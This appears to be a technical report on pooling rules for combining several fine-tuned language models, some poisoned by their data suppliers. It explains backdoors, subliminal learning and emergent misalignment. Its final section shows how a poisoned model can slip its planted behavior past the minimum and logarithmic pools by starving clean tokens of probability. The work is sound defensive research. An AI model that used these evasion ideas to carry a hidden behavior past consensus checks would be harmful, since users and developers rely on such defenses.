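# Which pooling rule best suppresses behavior held by a minority of language models

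## What does it mean to pool the outputs of several language models?

Pooling, in statistics, means combining several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one, and a pooling rule is the function that does this. For example, a newspaper might combine two forecasters' chances of rain into the single number it prints. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) survey decades of work on such rules in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* and find none that everyone accepts, partly because the right choice depends on the application. In this report, the distributions come from several language models, a few of which may have learned an unwanted behavior from their training data. The pooling rule determines how much of that behavior reaches the person reading the answer.

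### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The software repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

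The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives "Drink" probability 0.5 as the first token, "water" probability 0.4 after "Drink", and the end marker probability 0.9 after "Drink water". The answer "Drink water" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, so an answer of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.00003. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) relies on this calculation because it lets one model score an answer that another model wrote.

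A system can combine the models' probabilities for the next token, draw a token from the result, and repeat, or it can combine the probabilities that the models give to complete answers. The formulas are the same in both cases, so "outcome" below can mean a token or an answer.

### Several suppliers, some of them bad

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer might have several models for one job, starting from how developers get their data. A developer wants to teach a base model some skill by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more specific data set. The developer buys that data from several vendors, licenses it from partners or takes it from volunteers, then usually mixes everything and trains once. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes an attack on this setup, in which an outside data provider contributes a small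 part of the mixture and has no other access to the training. The victim trains on the mixture and deploys the result.

One might hope that a large mixture would dilute a bad contribution. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data, so adding clean data buys little. (They also note that infiltrating the contractors who write fine-tuning data is a plausible route, though researchers have studied its practicality less than that of tampering with public web pages.)

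The alternative is to keep the data sets apart, fine-tune one copy of the base model on each, and pool the copies. Narang and colleagues assume that the developer knows which supplier each example came from, and that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any single unwanted behavior. For example, if only three of eight suppliers teach the skill, at most two may teach the same unwanted behavior. Their other assumptions are pessimistic. A hostile supplier may know both the task and the base model and may corrupt every example it sells, and the developer doesn't know which suppliers are hostile.

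In this report, a poisoned model is one that learned an unwanted behavior from its supplier's data, whether by attack or by accident. A clean model gives that behavior only the usual low probability.

The deliberate case is data poisoning, where an attacker slips examples into the training set to change what the model does. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger, such as a phrase, appears in the prompt. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that outsiders could plant a backdoor by contributing instruction data, with a name like "James Bond" as the trigger and as few as a hundred examples. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

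In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. For example, one model is told to love cats and writes lists of numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't a number. A second model trained on those lists sometimes becomes fond of cats too, though a human reviewer would find nothing about cats in the data. Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ties it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when training updated all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the prompt format changed between training and use.

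Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that a model develops after narrow training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original case, in which a model fine-tuned only on insecure computer code went on to suggest violence as a way to get money quickly. This can happen without an attacker if a supplier's data has an odd property that nobody noticed.

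### The four pools

With $n$ models, $p_i(v)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to outcome $v$. Each model can have a weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to one. Equal weights are the natural choice when nobody knows which models to trust.

The **linear pool** is the weighted arithmetic mean:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, p_i(v).$$

Drawing from it amounts to picking a model at random, in proportion to the weights, and letting that model choose the outcome.

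The **logarithmic pool** is the weighted geometric mean, which is what one gets by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{log}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(v)^{w_i}.$$

The **minimum pool** takes the smallest probability that any model gives, and the **median pool** takes the middle one:

$$p_{\text{min}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z} \min_i p_i(v), \qquad p_{\text{med}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z} \operatorname{median}_i \, p_i(v).$$

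With an even number of models, the median is the average of the two middle values. In each formula, $Z$ is the sum of that rule's scores over all outcomes, so its value differs from rule to rule.

The four rules can give different results from the same model outputs. For example, three models answering a yes-or-no question might give "yes" the probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and "no" the probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. With equal weights, the linear pool puts "yes" at 0.5. The geometric means are 0.438 for "yes" and 0.458 for "no", and the logarithmic pool divides each by their sum, which puts "yes" at 0.489. The minimum pool does the same with the lowest probability for each token, 0.2 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", which puts "yes" at 0.4. The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so the median pool puts "yes" at 0.6. Only the median pool favors "yes"; the logarithmic and minimum pools favor "no", and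 the linear pool is tied.

### Rescaling, overlap, veto and abstention

**Rescaling** means dividing by $Z$. The linear pool doesn't need it, because an average of distributions already sums to one. The minimum scores in the example, 0.2 and 0.3, sum to 0.5, so rescaling doubles both. The minimum rule caps an outcome's score at the lowest probability any model gives it, but rescaling can raise the final probability above that cap. "Yes" ended at 0.4 although one model gave it 0.2. The median scores in the example sum to one, as they always do with two tokens, but with three tokens they may not. If each of three models gives 0.8 to a different token and 0.1 to the other two, every median is 0.1 and the sum is 0.3.

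**Overlap** measures how much probability a group of models has in common. For a group $S$ it is

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{v} \min_{i \in S} p_i(v),$$

which is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no common outcome. If one model gives "yes" and "no" 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, their overlap is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Overlap depends on the group one picks. For all three models in the earlier example it is 0.5, the same number that the minimum pool divides by, but the second and third models alone overlap by 0.9. Adding a model to a group can lower the overlap and can never raise it. In the work of Kalai and colleagues the overlap that matters is the one among the safe models, which the developer cannot compute directly without knowing which models those are.

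A **veto** is one model's power to push an outcome's score to or near zero by giving that outcome little probability. Suppose one model gives "yes" 0.01 and another gives it 0.81. The minimum is 0.01, so the first model has a veto, although rescaling raises the score to 0.05 because the second model gave "no" only 0.19. The arithmetic mean is 0.41, so it gives the first model no veto. The geometric mean is 0.09. It would be zero if the first model gave "yes" zero, so the logarithmic pool, which uses the geometric mean, has a veto, though a weak one when the probabilities are small but above zero. Narang and colleagues deny that the logarithmic pool has a veto in any useful sense, because when one model raises a token's probability and another leaves it at the base model's level, part of the increase survives under both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. With the median of three or more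 models, no single model has a veto.

Nothing in the arithmetic reserves the veto for clean models. A poisoned model can use it against a perfectly good token.

**Abstention** means returning no answer when the models agree too little. The system has to abstain if one model gives "yes" probability 1 and the other gives "no" probability 1, because both minimum scores are zero and can't be rescaled. A designer can also choose to let the system abstain when the models partly agree. For example, the two models with an overlap of 0.3 have minimum scores of 0.2 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The minimum pool rescales these to 0.67 and 0.33. A system that may abstain can use them unchanged, answering "yes" with probability 0.2, "no" with probability 0.1, and abstaining with probability 0.7. Consensus sampling, the algorithm that Kalai and colleagues propose, can also abstain.

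### Two families of rules

The four pools are easier to compare as points on two scales. Koliander and colleagues describe the first, the power means, under the name of Hölder pooling. Each score has the form

$$M_\alpha(v) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, p_i(v)^{\alpha} \right)^{1/\alpha},$$

followed by rescaling. An exponent of $\alpha = 1$ gives the linear pool. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 the score becomes the geometric mean, and at $\alpha = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which leans further toward small values. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity the score approaches the minimum, provided every model has some weight. One can see why by trying $\alpha = -50$ on the three "yes" probabilities: 0.2 to the power −50 is so much larger than the same power of 0.6 or 0.7 that the other two drop out of the sum, and the score comes to 0.204.

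The second family, the order statistics, sorts the models' probabilities for an outcome and takes the value at a fixed position. Narang and colleagues call this a quorum. The score is the $q$-th largest probability, so fewer than $q$ models cannot raise it by themselves. For an odd number of models, $q = (n+1)/2$ gives the median. Setting $q = 1$ gives the maximum, and $q = n$ gives the minimum, which is therefore an endpoint of both families.

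| Rule | Family | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | "Yes" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (linear pool) | power mean, α = 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mean (logarithmic pool) | power mean, α → 0 | 0.438 | 0.458 | 0.489 |
| Harmonic mean | power mean, α = −1 | 0.371 | 0.424 | 0.467 |
| Minimum | both | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Median | order statistic, q = 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
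| Maximum | order statistic, q = 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.467 |

The families differ in how they treat an extreme value. Except at the limits, a power mean uses every model's number, so any change in one model changes the score. An order statistic responds only to the value at its chosen position. If the third model raises its "yes" from 0.7 to 0.99, the arithmetic mean climbs from 0.5 to about 0.6, while the median stays at 0.6 and the minimum score for "yes" stays at 0.2. (The minimum score for "no" does fall, from 0.3 to 0.01, and rescaling passes that on to "yes".)

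One variant, the base-relative minimum, fits neither family because it also needs the base model. For each outcome, it measures how far each fine-tuned model has moved the probability from the base model's. If all the moves are in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest one. If the directions differ, it uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1.

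### Two numbers to judge a defense by

A defense can be judged by how much unwanted behavior remains and how much wanted behavior is lost. Narang and colleagues measure both for multi-source consensus distillation, their method of training one new model on the pooled answers. They call the rate of unwanted behavior "cost" and the rate of wanted behavior "benefit". Either measure alone is easy to make perfect, because a system that always abstains has no cost, and one that ignores the problem and trains on everything may lose no benefit.

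Abstention makes it harder to choose a measure of harm. If a system answers 10 of 100 requests and one answer is harmful, the harm rate is 1 percent of requests but 10 percent of answers. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the user can simply ask someone else. The base model's rate also matters, because a clean model sometimes gives bad advice too, and only the excess is due to the supplier. Domingues and colleagues measure coherence, capability and refusals alongside misbehavior, because a careless grader can mistake a fine-tuned model that has merely become less competent for a misaligned one.

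## What do the theorems on pooling say each rule preserves?

The statisticians who first studied pooling usually had a panel of human experts in mind. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the early work. In much of the theory, researchers list properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and work out which rules have all of them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) points out that the list may fit one family of rules, several families or none. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew) calls its axioms a wish list, because they can rarely all be satisfied together.

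For someone trying to suppress a planted behavior, the theorems are mostly useful for showing which other property a rule must give up if it lets one clean model block an outcome.

One small example illustrates all the axioms. A user asks three models to recommend a drink. Models 1 and 2 are clean, though they disagree about water and tea. The supplier of model 3 covertly added advertising for cola.

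| | Water | Tea | Cola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

### Five axioms

**Unanimity** requires that if all the models give the same distribution, the pool returns that distribution. If models 2 and 3 both gave model 1's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pool would have to return those probabilities too. The linear, logarithmic, minimum and median pools all satisfy this requirement.

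This axiom is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only when the models agree on every probability. Suppose two models both give cola 0.1, but one gives water 0.8 and tea 0.1 while the other gives water 0.1 and tea 0.8. The minimum is 0.1 for every drink, so the minimum pool rescales cola to one third. The logarithmic pool puts cola at 0.15 and the linear pool at 0.1. In *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) define a stronger property, "convexity", which requires a pooled probability always to lie between the lowest and highest that the models give. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic and minimum pools don't.

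**Zero preservation** requires the pool to give an outcome probability zero if every model does. If no model ever recommends seawater, the pool can't either. A rule that mixed in a small share of a uniform distribution over all liquids would violate this. A veto is a much stronger property, because one model's zero is enough to make the pool's probability zero. Allard and colleagues call the veto the "0/1 forcing property" and suggest keeping all probabilities between, say, 0.001 and 0.999, because the rule gives no answer when one source assigns an outcome probability 0 and another assigns it 1.

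**Event-wise independence** requires the pooled probability of an event, meaning a set of outcomes such as "water or tea", to depend only on the probabilities that the models give to that event. Suppose model 2's probabilities for water and tea change from 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.3, while its probability for cola stays at 0.1. No model's probability for cola has changed, so the pooled probability for cola shouldn't change either. It stays at 0.267 in the linear pool, but falls from 0.25 to 0.2 in the minimum pool, from 0.143 to 0.1 in the median pool, and from 0.231 to 0.210 in the logarithmic pool. It falls in these three pools because of rescaling. When the clean models agree more closely about water and tea, those drinks get higher scores and cola gets a smaller share of the total.

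**Marginalization** requires that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. For example, one could merge water and tea into "not cola" and pool two outcomes instead of three. Dietrich and List report McConway's proof that marginalization and event-wise independence are equivalent.

**External Bayesianity** requires that when all the models receive the same evidence, updating each model and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating. A Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each outcome by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that outcome were true, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the evidence is that the kitchen has run out of cola, the likelihoods are 1 for water, 1 for tea and 0 for cola, so updating removes cola and rescales the other two.

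The following table tests the four pools on the last two axioms, using the original numbers and equal weights.

| Pool | Cola, with three drinks | Cola, after merging water and tea | Water, pool then update | Water, update then pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| Logarithmic | 0.231 | 0.209 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Minimum | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.471 |
| Median | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

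The linear pool satisfies marginalization but not external Bayesianity, and the logarithmic pool does the opposite. The minimum and median pools satisfy neither. With the minimum pool, pooling before updating favors water over tea by two to one, while updating before pooling slightly favors tea.

### What singles out the linear pool

With more than two outcomes, linear pools with fixed, non-negative weights that sum to one are the only rules that satisfy event-wise independence and unanimity. Dietrich and List credit the theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981), who used zero preservation in place of unanimity. The theorem covers every combination of input distributions, including ones with zeros.

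This is surprising because event-wise independence allows a different formula for every event, and each formula could be arbitrarily complicated. The proof shows why the choice is much narrower than this suggests.

By event-wise independence, each event $E$ has some function $D_E$ that turns the models' probabilities for $E$ into the pooled one. If all the models agree on a distribution that rules $E$ out, unanimity makes the pool rule it out too, so $D_E(0, \dots, 0) = 0$. Now let model $i$ give $x_i$ to water, $y_i$ to tea and whatever is left to cola. The pooled probabilities of water and tea must add up to that of "water or tea":

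$$D_{\text{water or tea}}(x_1 + y_1, \dots, x_n + y_n) = D_{\text{water}}(x_1, \dots, x_n) + D_{\text{tea}}(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

Setting every $y_i$ to zero shows that "water or tea" has the same function as water, and setting every $x_i$ to zero shows that it has the same function as tea. The same argument works for any other pair, so there is only one function, $D$, and it is additive: $D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)$.

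Because $D$ is additive and never negative, it must be a weighted sum. Suppose only model 1 gives an event any probability. By additivity, $D(0.5, 0, \dots, 0)$ is half of $D(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and the same proportionality holds for every other fraction. Since $D$ is never negative, additivity also implies that it can't fall as a model's probability rises, so the proportionality extends to the irrational values between fractions. Model 1's contribution is therefore $w_1 x_1$, where $w_1 = D(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Adding the contributions of all the models gives $D(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. By unanimity, $D(1, \dots, 1) = 1$, so the weights sum to one.

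The argument needs the third outcome to absorb the leftover probability. With only "yes" and "no", $x_i + y_i$ is always 1, so the argument shows only that the pooled "yes" and "no" must sum to one. The medians of "yes" and "no" sum to one without rescaling, so for yes-or-no questions the median satisfies both axioms even though it isn't a linear pool.

Under the theorem, each model's weight must also be the same for every outcome. Dietrich and List would have liked to let weights vary, since an expert may know more about some events than others, but the resulting probabilities might not sum to 1. A developer could still change the weights from prompt to prompt, because each prompt is a separate pooling problem.

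Without unanimity, slightly more rules survive. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that marginalization by itself leaves the form

$$p(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, p_i(v) + \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big) Q(v),$$

where $Q$ is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the models. Some weights can even be negative, within limits. Koliander and colleagues suggest reading $Q$ as the opinion of whoever does the pooling. For language models it could be the base model's distribution for that prompt, which would dilute every supplier's influence, good or bad.

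Dietrich and List offer two practical arguments for event-wise independence. A panel can settle one event at a time, and nobody can shift the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events. They also object that the axiom makes little sense for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", because it makes the pooled probability depend only on what each expert thinks of the combination, when one could look at snow and wind separately. For a language model, the practical benefit is that it doesn't matter whether one counts "cola" and "Cola" as one outcome or two.

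### What singles out the logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool passes external Bayesianity because its weights sum to one. If $L(v)$ is the likelihood and $c_i$ is the number by which model $i$ divides when it rescales, then pooling the updated models gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{p_i(v) L(v)}{c_i} \right)^{w_i} = \frac{L(v)^{w_1 + \dots + w_n}}{\prod_i c_i^{w_i}} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(v)^{w_i}.$$

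The exponent of $L(v)$ is 1, and the denominator is the same for every outcome, so rescaling removes it. This leaves the old pool multiplied by the likelihood, which is the same result as pooling first and then updating. The minimum fails at this step because each model divides by its own $c_i$, so a different model may then be the lowest. In the drinks example, model 2 had the lowest probability for water both before and after the update, but the lowest probability for tea rose from 0.1 to 0.25 because model 3 had so little probability left after cola was ruled out.

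Showing that only the logarithmic pool satisfies external Bayesianity is harder. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the rules that satisfy the axiom and gave conditions under which such a rule reduces to a geometric mean. External Bayesianity and unanimity aren't enough, because the weights could still vary with the models' distributions in certain systematic ways. Extra axioms rule this out, but Dietrich and List consider them technical and not very compelling in themselves.

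One version of the theorem adds a fairly natural axiom, the likelihood principle, which requires an outcome's score before rescaling to depend only on the models' probabilities for that outcome, through the same formula for every outcome. Koliander and colleagues state that only the logarithmic pools satisfy both this principle and external Bayesianity, provided the variable is continuous and every density is positive. The minimum and the median satisfy the likelihood principle, so the theorem implies that they fail external Bayesianity for continuous variables.

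Tokens are discrete, however, so negative weights are allowed again. For example, a rule can square model 1's probability for each token, divide by model 2's and rescale. The weights are 2 and −1, which sum to one, so the rule passes both tests. It shifts probability away from the tokens model 2 favors. That could suppress a planted behavior very well, but only if the developer already knew which model was poisoned.

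### Why one cannot have both

The only pooling rule that satisfies both marginalization and external Bayesianity is dictatorship, which copies one fixed model. Genest proved a version of this in *A Conflict between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* and called the result generally unacceptable. Koliander and colleagues extended it to positive densities.

The reason is easiest to see in the linear pool. If one pools first and then updates, the result is still a weighted average of the updated models, but the weights have changed:

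$$w_i' = \frac{w_i c_i}{\sum_j w_j c_j}, \qquad c_i = \sum_v p_i(v) L(v).$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gave to the evidence. Models 1 and 2 each gave 0.9 to "not cola" and model 3 gave it 0.4, so pooling first and then updating lowers model 3's weight from 0.33 to 0.18. If one updates first and then pools, model 3 keeps its weight of 0.33. The two orders can agree for every possible piece of evidence only if one model has all the weight, because otherwise some evidence would change the weights. Using the fixed distribution $Q$ alone doesn't solve the problem either, because $Q$ doesn't respond to evidence.

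In this example, pooling first has a defensive advantage because the poisoned model loses influence when evidence counts against it. A developer shouldn't rely on this advantage, since ordinary evidence won't lower the weight of a backdoored model.

Independence preservation, another axiom that can lead to dictatorship, requires that two events stay independent in the pool if they are independent according to every model. Genest showed that if a rule also satisfies marginalization, the pool must either match one fixed expert or be a fixed $Q$ that gives every event probability 0 or 1. Allard and colleagues agree with Genest and Zidek that one shouldn't impose independence preservation. Dietrich and List add that experts may agree by accident that two events are independent, without any insight into the causes, and that there is then little reason to preserve that independence.

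Dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms that Koliander and colleagues list, so counting axioms is a poor way to choose a rule, especially when the dictator might be the poisoned model.

### Closest to all the models at once

One can also derive pooling rules without axioms, by asking which single distribution is closest to all the models. The answer depends on how one measures distance. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

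$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ becomes large when $q$ gives very little probability to something that $p$ considers likely, whereas $q$ can give some probability to things that $p$ considers unlikely without much penalty.

First put the models on the left and look for the $q$ with the smallest weighted total. Expanding the logarithm gives

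$$\sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q) = \text{constant} - \sum_v p_{\text{lin}}(v) \log q(v),$$

where the constant doesn't involve $q$. The remaining term is the cross-entropy between the linear pool and $q$, and it is smallest when $q = p_{\text{lin}}$. This makes sense, because $q$ has to leave room for everything that any of the models considers likely, including the cola.

With the models on the right, the same kind of expansion gives

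$$\sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_i) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{\prod_i p_i(v)^{w_i}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{log}}) - \log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the number that the logarithmic pool divides by. Only the divergence depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p_{\text{log}}$. Now the penalty is for putting probability where some model puts very little, so the answer leans toward what the models have in common.

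Koliander and colleagues prove that a wider family of divergences yields the power means in the same way, one for each exponent. The minimum is a limit of these means, but it is more natural to think of it as an intersection. Narang and colleagues describe the minimum scores as the most probability one can keep without exceeding what any model gives.

These derivations bear on a defense that looks quite different from pooling. A developer could train one new model, the student, on all the suppliers' data while penalizing its KL divergence from several teachers, each trained on one supplier's data. One might expect the penalty to hold the student back from anything that only one teacher does. Narang and colleagues show that it doesn't. At a given point in the text, the penalty alone is smallest when the student equals the teachers' arithmetic or geometric mean, depending on the direction of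 the divergence. With two teachers, if one has raised a token to ten times its base probability and the other has left it alone, the arithmetic mean is 5.5 times the base probability and the logarithmic pool at least 3.2 times. (The proof leaves out the training data itself, which would contain the poisoned examples and so would hardly help.)

### Multiplicative pooling

The logarithmic pool averages what the models have learned, but sometimes a pooling rule should add that information together. Dietrich and List distinguish experts who have interpreted the same information differently from experts who each have private information. Suppose several climate scientists start from a much lower prior probability, collect separate evidence, and each conclude that an event has a probability of 0.9. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above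 0.9. The rule should therefore not satisfy unanimity or convexity in that case, since either would keep the group's probability at 0.9. Allard and colleagues make the same point about geology, where sources such as a seismic survey and a core sample usually provide different information.

Multiplicative pooling, which Dietrich proposed in 2010, multiplies the models' probabilities and corrects for their common starting point $p_0$:

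$$p_{\text{mult}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z} \, p_0(v) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i(v)}{p_0(v)}.$$

The correction keeps the rule from counting the prior $n$ times. If no model has learned anything, every ratio is 1 and the pool returns $p_0$. For models fine-tuned from one base model, the base model's distribution is an obvious candidate for $p_0$.

Suppose the base model gives cola a probability of 0.1 and "not cola" 0.9, and fine-tuning raises cola to 0.2 in all three models. The linear, logarithmic, minimum and median pools all return 0.2, as unanimity requires. The multiplicative pool returns 0.56.

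Individualwise Bayesianity requires that the result be the same whether one expert receives some evidence before pooling or the whole group receives it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that when all probabilities are positive, only the multiplicative pools satisfy this axiom. These pools satisfy it because multiplying one factor of a product by the likelihood $L$ multiplies the whole product by $L$.

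This axiom is almost the worst choice for suppressing a minority's behavior, because it makes the pool treat whatever one model has learned as genuine evidence, at full strength. If only model 3 raises the probability of cola from 0.1 to 0.2 and the others stay at 0.1, the multiplicative pool returns 0.2, compared with 0.133 for the linear pool and 0.127 for the logarithmic one. Two models with the same poison would reinforce each other. Dietrich and List warn that even with honest sources, the axiom is less compelling when the private information is correlated, as it would be if two suppliers had copied the same website.

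The logarithmic pool has a similar form, with each ratio $p_i(v)/p_0(v)$ raised to the power $w_i$. On a log scale, the logarithmic pool therefore averages the suppliers' changes to the base model, while the multiplicative pool adds them. The base-relative minimum keeps only the smallest shared change. It starts with the base model's probability for an outcome and, if that lies outside the range of the fine-tuned models' probabilities, moves it to the nearest end of the range.

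### Honest experts and poisoned ones

All these axioms assume that the experts report what they believe. None was written to limit how far one false distribution, such as a poisoned model's, can move the result. The arguments for the axioms do address manipulation, but by people outside the panel. Dietrich and List worry about an agenda setter who adds events to the list and about someone who releases information at a convenient moment.

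Some of these properties don't help suppress a minority's behavior. Under unanimity, the pool must reproduce any behavior that every model has, including a flaw they all share. Zero preservation applies only when every model, including the poisoned one, gives the unwanted outcome probability zero, so there is nothing to suppress.

With three or more outcomes, the linear pool is the only event-wise independent rule that respects unanimity, and it can't let each of several models veto an outcome. If a designer wants a rule that respects unanimity and lets any clean model block cola, the pooled probability of cola will therefore depend on how much the models disagree about water and tea. The linear pool does guarantee that one model can never move any probability by more than its own weight. The minimum pool has no comparable guarantee, since a poisoned model can veto water and tea, and rescaling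 can then raise the probability of cola.

Dietrich and List conclude that one can justify linear pooling as a fair procedure but not as a good way to combine knowledge. Here, fairness means that the attacker gets a proportional share of the output, though it is a reasonable aim for a committee. Arguments based on combining knowledge support the logarithmic and multiplicative pools. In simulations by Allard and colleagues, the logarithmic pool predicted best and the linear pool worst, but those simulations had no hostile source, so they give little reason to expect the same ranking under attack.

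Engineers who track aircraft or ships with several sensors face something closer to the poisoning problem, because sensors can both miss real targets and report false ones. According to Koliander and colleagues, the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to missed detections, and the linear pool is more sensitive to false reports, called clutter. A planted behavior resembles clutter, and a useful skill that one supplier failed to teach resembles a missed detection, so a rule that is good at removing planted behaviors will tend to lose some of these skills too.

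A supra-Bayesian observer, who treats the models' distributions as data and updates on them, could in principle allow for dishonest sources by including the chance that a supplier is hostile. The observer needs a probability for every possible set of reports given each possible truth, and Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could specify such a detailed probability model in practice. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, find conditions under which the calculation is simple and agrees with the logarithmic pool, but they describe these conditions as restrictive.

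The table below lists the properties of each rule for at least three outcomes, at least two models and positive weights. It assumes that some outcome has a score above zero. A veto here means forcing an outcome's score to zero.

| Rule | Unanimity | Zero preservation | Marginalization and event-wise independence | External Bayesianity | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | yes | yes | yes | no | no one, short of all the models |
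| Logarithmic pool | yes | yes | no | yes | any one model, but only weakly unless it gives exactly zero |
| Multiplicative pool | no | yes | no | no | any one model that gives zero |
| Minimum pool | yes | yes | no | no | any one model |
| Median pool (three or more models) | yes | yes | no | no | any group of more than half the models |
| Quorum rule | yes | yes | no | no | any n − q + 1 models |
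| Base-relative minimum | yes | yes | no | no | only all the models together, though any one can cancel a change that the others share |
| Dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | yes | the dictator |

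## How much of a poisoned model's behavior survives each rule?

An attacker can set both the probability that a poisoned model gives an unwanted token and the probabilities it gives other tokens. Under some rules, a poisoned model does most of its damage by giving good tokens almost no probability.

### One poisoned model among five

Suppose five models each have a weight of 0.2, and the next token can only be A, B or X. A and B continue the text normally, and X starts a planted behavior. The four clean models each give A, B and X probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The poisoned model gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

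The linear pool averages the five probabilities for X:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(X) = \frac{4 \times 0.01 + 0.90}{5} = 0.188.$$

In the logarithmic pool, the four clean models have a combined exponent of 0.8 and the poisoned model has 0.2. The score for A is $0.60^{0.8} \times 0.05^{0.2} = 0.365$. The same calculation gives 0.259 for B and 0.025 for X. These scores total 0.648, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives X a probability of 0.038.

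The minimum scores are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01. They sum to 0.11, so normalizing them raises X from 0.01 to 0.091. The medians are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, which already sum to one, so the median pool matches the clean models exactly.

The next table repeats the calculation for a milder poisoned model and for two more extreme ones. The clean models don't change.

| Poisoned model's A, B and X | Linear | Logarithmic | Minimum | Median |
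|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.545, 0.355, 0.10 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 18.8% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999 | 20.8% | 9.2% | 90.9% | 1% |
| 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹², almost 1 | 20.8% | 85% | nearly 100% | 1% |

In the top row, the minimum pool removes almost everything the poisoned model added. In the bottom row, it is the worst of the four, and the logarithmic pool is also far worse than a plain average. Between the last two rows, the poisoned model's probability for X rises by only 0.001, so the linear pool hardly changes. The poisoned model's probabilities for A and B fall by a factor of 500 million.

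### The veto turned against the clean answers

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts the linear pool's lack of a veto as a disadvantage. It treats an agent as a collection of smaller agents and favors the logarithmic pool because every member can block an outcome it strongly disfavors. That veto is sensible if every member deserves protection, but here the poisoned model can use it to block A and B.

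To see how this works in the minimum pool, let the poisoned model give A and B a small probability $\varepsilon$ each and the rest to X. The clean models hold X's score at 0.01, while the poisoned model holds the scores of A and B at $\varepsilon$. After rescaling,

$$p_{\text{min}}(X) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 2\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, X's pooled probability is 20 percent, the same as under the linear pool. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, it is 50 percent. The clean models' veto keeps X's score at or below 0.01 throughout, but that stops helping once the scores of A and B are even lower.

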